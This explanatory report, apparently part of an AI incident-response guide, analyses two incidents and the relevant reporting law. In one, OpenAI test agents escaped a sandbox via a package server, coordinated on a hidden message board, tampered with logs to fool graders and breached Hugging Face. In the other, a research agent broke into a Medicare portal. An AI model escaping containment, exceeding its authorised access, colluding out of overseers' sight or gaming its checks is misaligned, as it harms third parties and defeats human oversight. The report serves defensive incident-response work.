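In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment but reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

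OpenAI had received several warnings:

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI responders, after an automated alert | A scan of the internal network, which they traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
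| 5 July | OpenAI responders, after an outage and an alert | An unauthorised account and a takeover of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | It disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI responders, after an automated alert | Unusual requests linked to ExploitGym | An investigation |
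| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI stopped the evaluations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The 27 June alert is the most useful test of the published guidance. OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the run continue, but they may have expected hacking because ExploitGym is supposed to produce it. A network scan during such a test is weak evidence of an outside attacker but much stronger evidence that an agent has gone beyond its assigned target. Responders also knew by then that agents were using the package server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network.

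Following the coalition's prompt-injection playbook would probably not have helped them. No outsider had injected an instruction, so the scan for known attack patterns might well have found nothing and ended the procedure. The framework's broader category of rogue agents fits better. Using it would have brought the case to the incident commander, who could have weighed the drawbacks of pausing the evaluation against the harm of letting it continue.

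Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack, which used a different flaw. On 5 July, OpenAI did much of what the coalition recommends. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then blocked the vulnerable functions before restarting the evaluations. But early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the known software flaw but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for ways out of the test environment. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

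OpenAI later found part of the cause in the test itself. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Messages between agents then drew other agents into the activity. The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around OpenAI's coding product cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed assistant would behave this way.

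### The records of the attack

OpenAI could reconstruct much of what happened because it had the agents' recorded actions and reasoning, the preserved server storage and the messages between agents. Hugging Face had independent evidence, including the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used to store files. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

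Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, also examined the records, working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026, same title) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, at about 1,200. That period began after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so the account of how staff handled those alerts comes mainly from OpenAI.

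Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scoring program, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders or monitors received. Tamper-proof logs are therefore useful even if an outside attacker is unlikely.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted an explicit threshold, which the published procedures lack, although it is a time limit rather than a probability. Automated monitors examine an agent's reasoning and tool calls, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

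This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless someone saw a need to stop it. An hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters. It would be too slow for the builder's assistant, which can send an email in seconds.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate knowing what the agents had done, and it gives no false-positive rate, so the risk of alert fatigue is unclear. But a paused evaluation can usually restart, so false alarms are more tolerable here than in an assistant where they would interrupt customers.

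### The breach that nobody noticed: Medicare

An earlier, similar incident at OpenAI had gone unnoticed. On 18 June 2026, an internal research agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

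Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public about security flaws. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

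The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. It described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia began by checking whether it was real. An intrusion that has already happened calls for a different response, including searching for other access and deciding what to do about the affected system. A first notice should therefore state plainly that unauthorised access has occurred, and give the time, the system and what remains unknown.

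OpenAI had a record of the agent's run, and Services Australia had server logs, which it used in September to check OpenAI's account. But logs help detect a breach only if someone has a reason to search them or has set up a rule to do so. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have remained undiscovered without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

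Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff saw the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The coalition's sample playbook for stolen cloud credentials similarly places notification of regulators and customers after an audit of the access logs. The Medicare case is a good argument for sending a short, provisional notice before the audit. Kwon himself told the inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). OpenAI later notified the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC.

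In both cases, OpenAI's agents exceeded their task without an outsider manipulating them, but their unexpected actions were clearly security events. Hugging Face and Services Australia were compromised because an outside system gained access to what they held. An operator who closes an alert after ruling out prompt injection may therefore overlook harm that its own agent is doing to someone else.

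### When suspicion starts a legal deadline

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal-data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A breach can be accidental. If the builder's assistant sends clients' names and addresses to a stranger because the model invented the recipient, that can be a reportable breach even though no attacker caused it.

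An odd output alone does not usually start the 72-hour reporting period. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first but expects it to begin promptly. Suppose the assistant's supplier receives an alert at 10:40 on Monday, confirms at 14:00 that a stranger received the clients' details, and tells the builder at 15:00. The supplier processes the data on the builder's behalf and must inform him without undue delay. The builder's firm decides how the data is used, so it must normally report the breach, and its 72 hours end at 15:00 on Thursday. It can send a partial report first and add details later.

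Article 73 of the EU AI Act is narrower and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers generally must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. Within those limits, they must report as soon as they establish a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Before informing the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, which is another reason to copy evidence before making repairs.

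Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so its deadlines should have little practical effect before those dates. Polygraf AI's *AI Incident Response Playbook* still gives August 2026 as the start date for the two-day deadline. An assistant that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but an ordinary email assistant probably would not. Article 55 has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

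The 72-hour rule and Article 73 probably would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach sooner, because OpenAI found no sign of access to personal data and the agent was not a high-risk product. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. The Coalition for Secure AI lists further rules for banks, health data and critical infrastructure, and advises organisations to ask a lawyer which ones apply. An operator can get this advice before an incident and keep it with the contact details of the person who can switch the assistant off.
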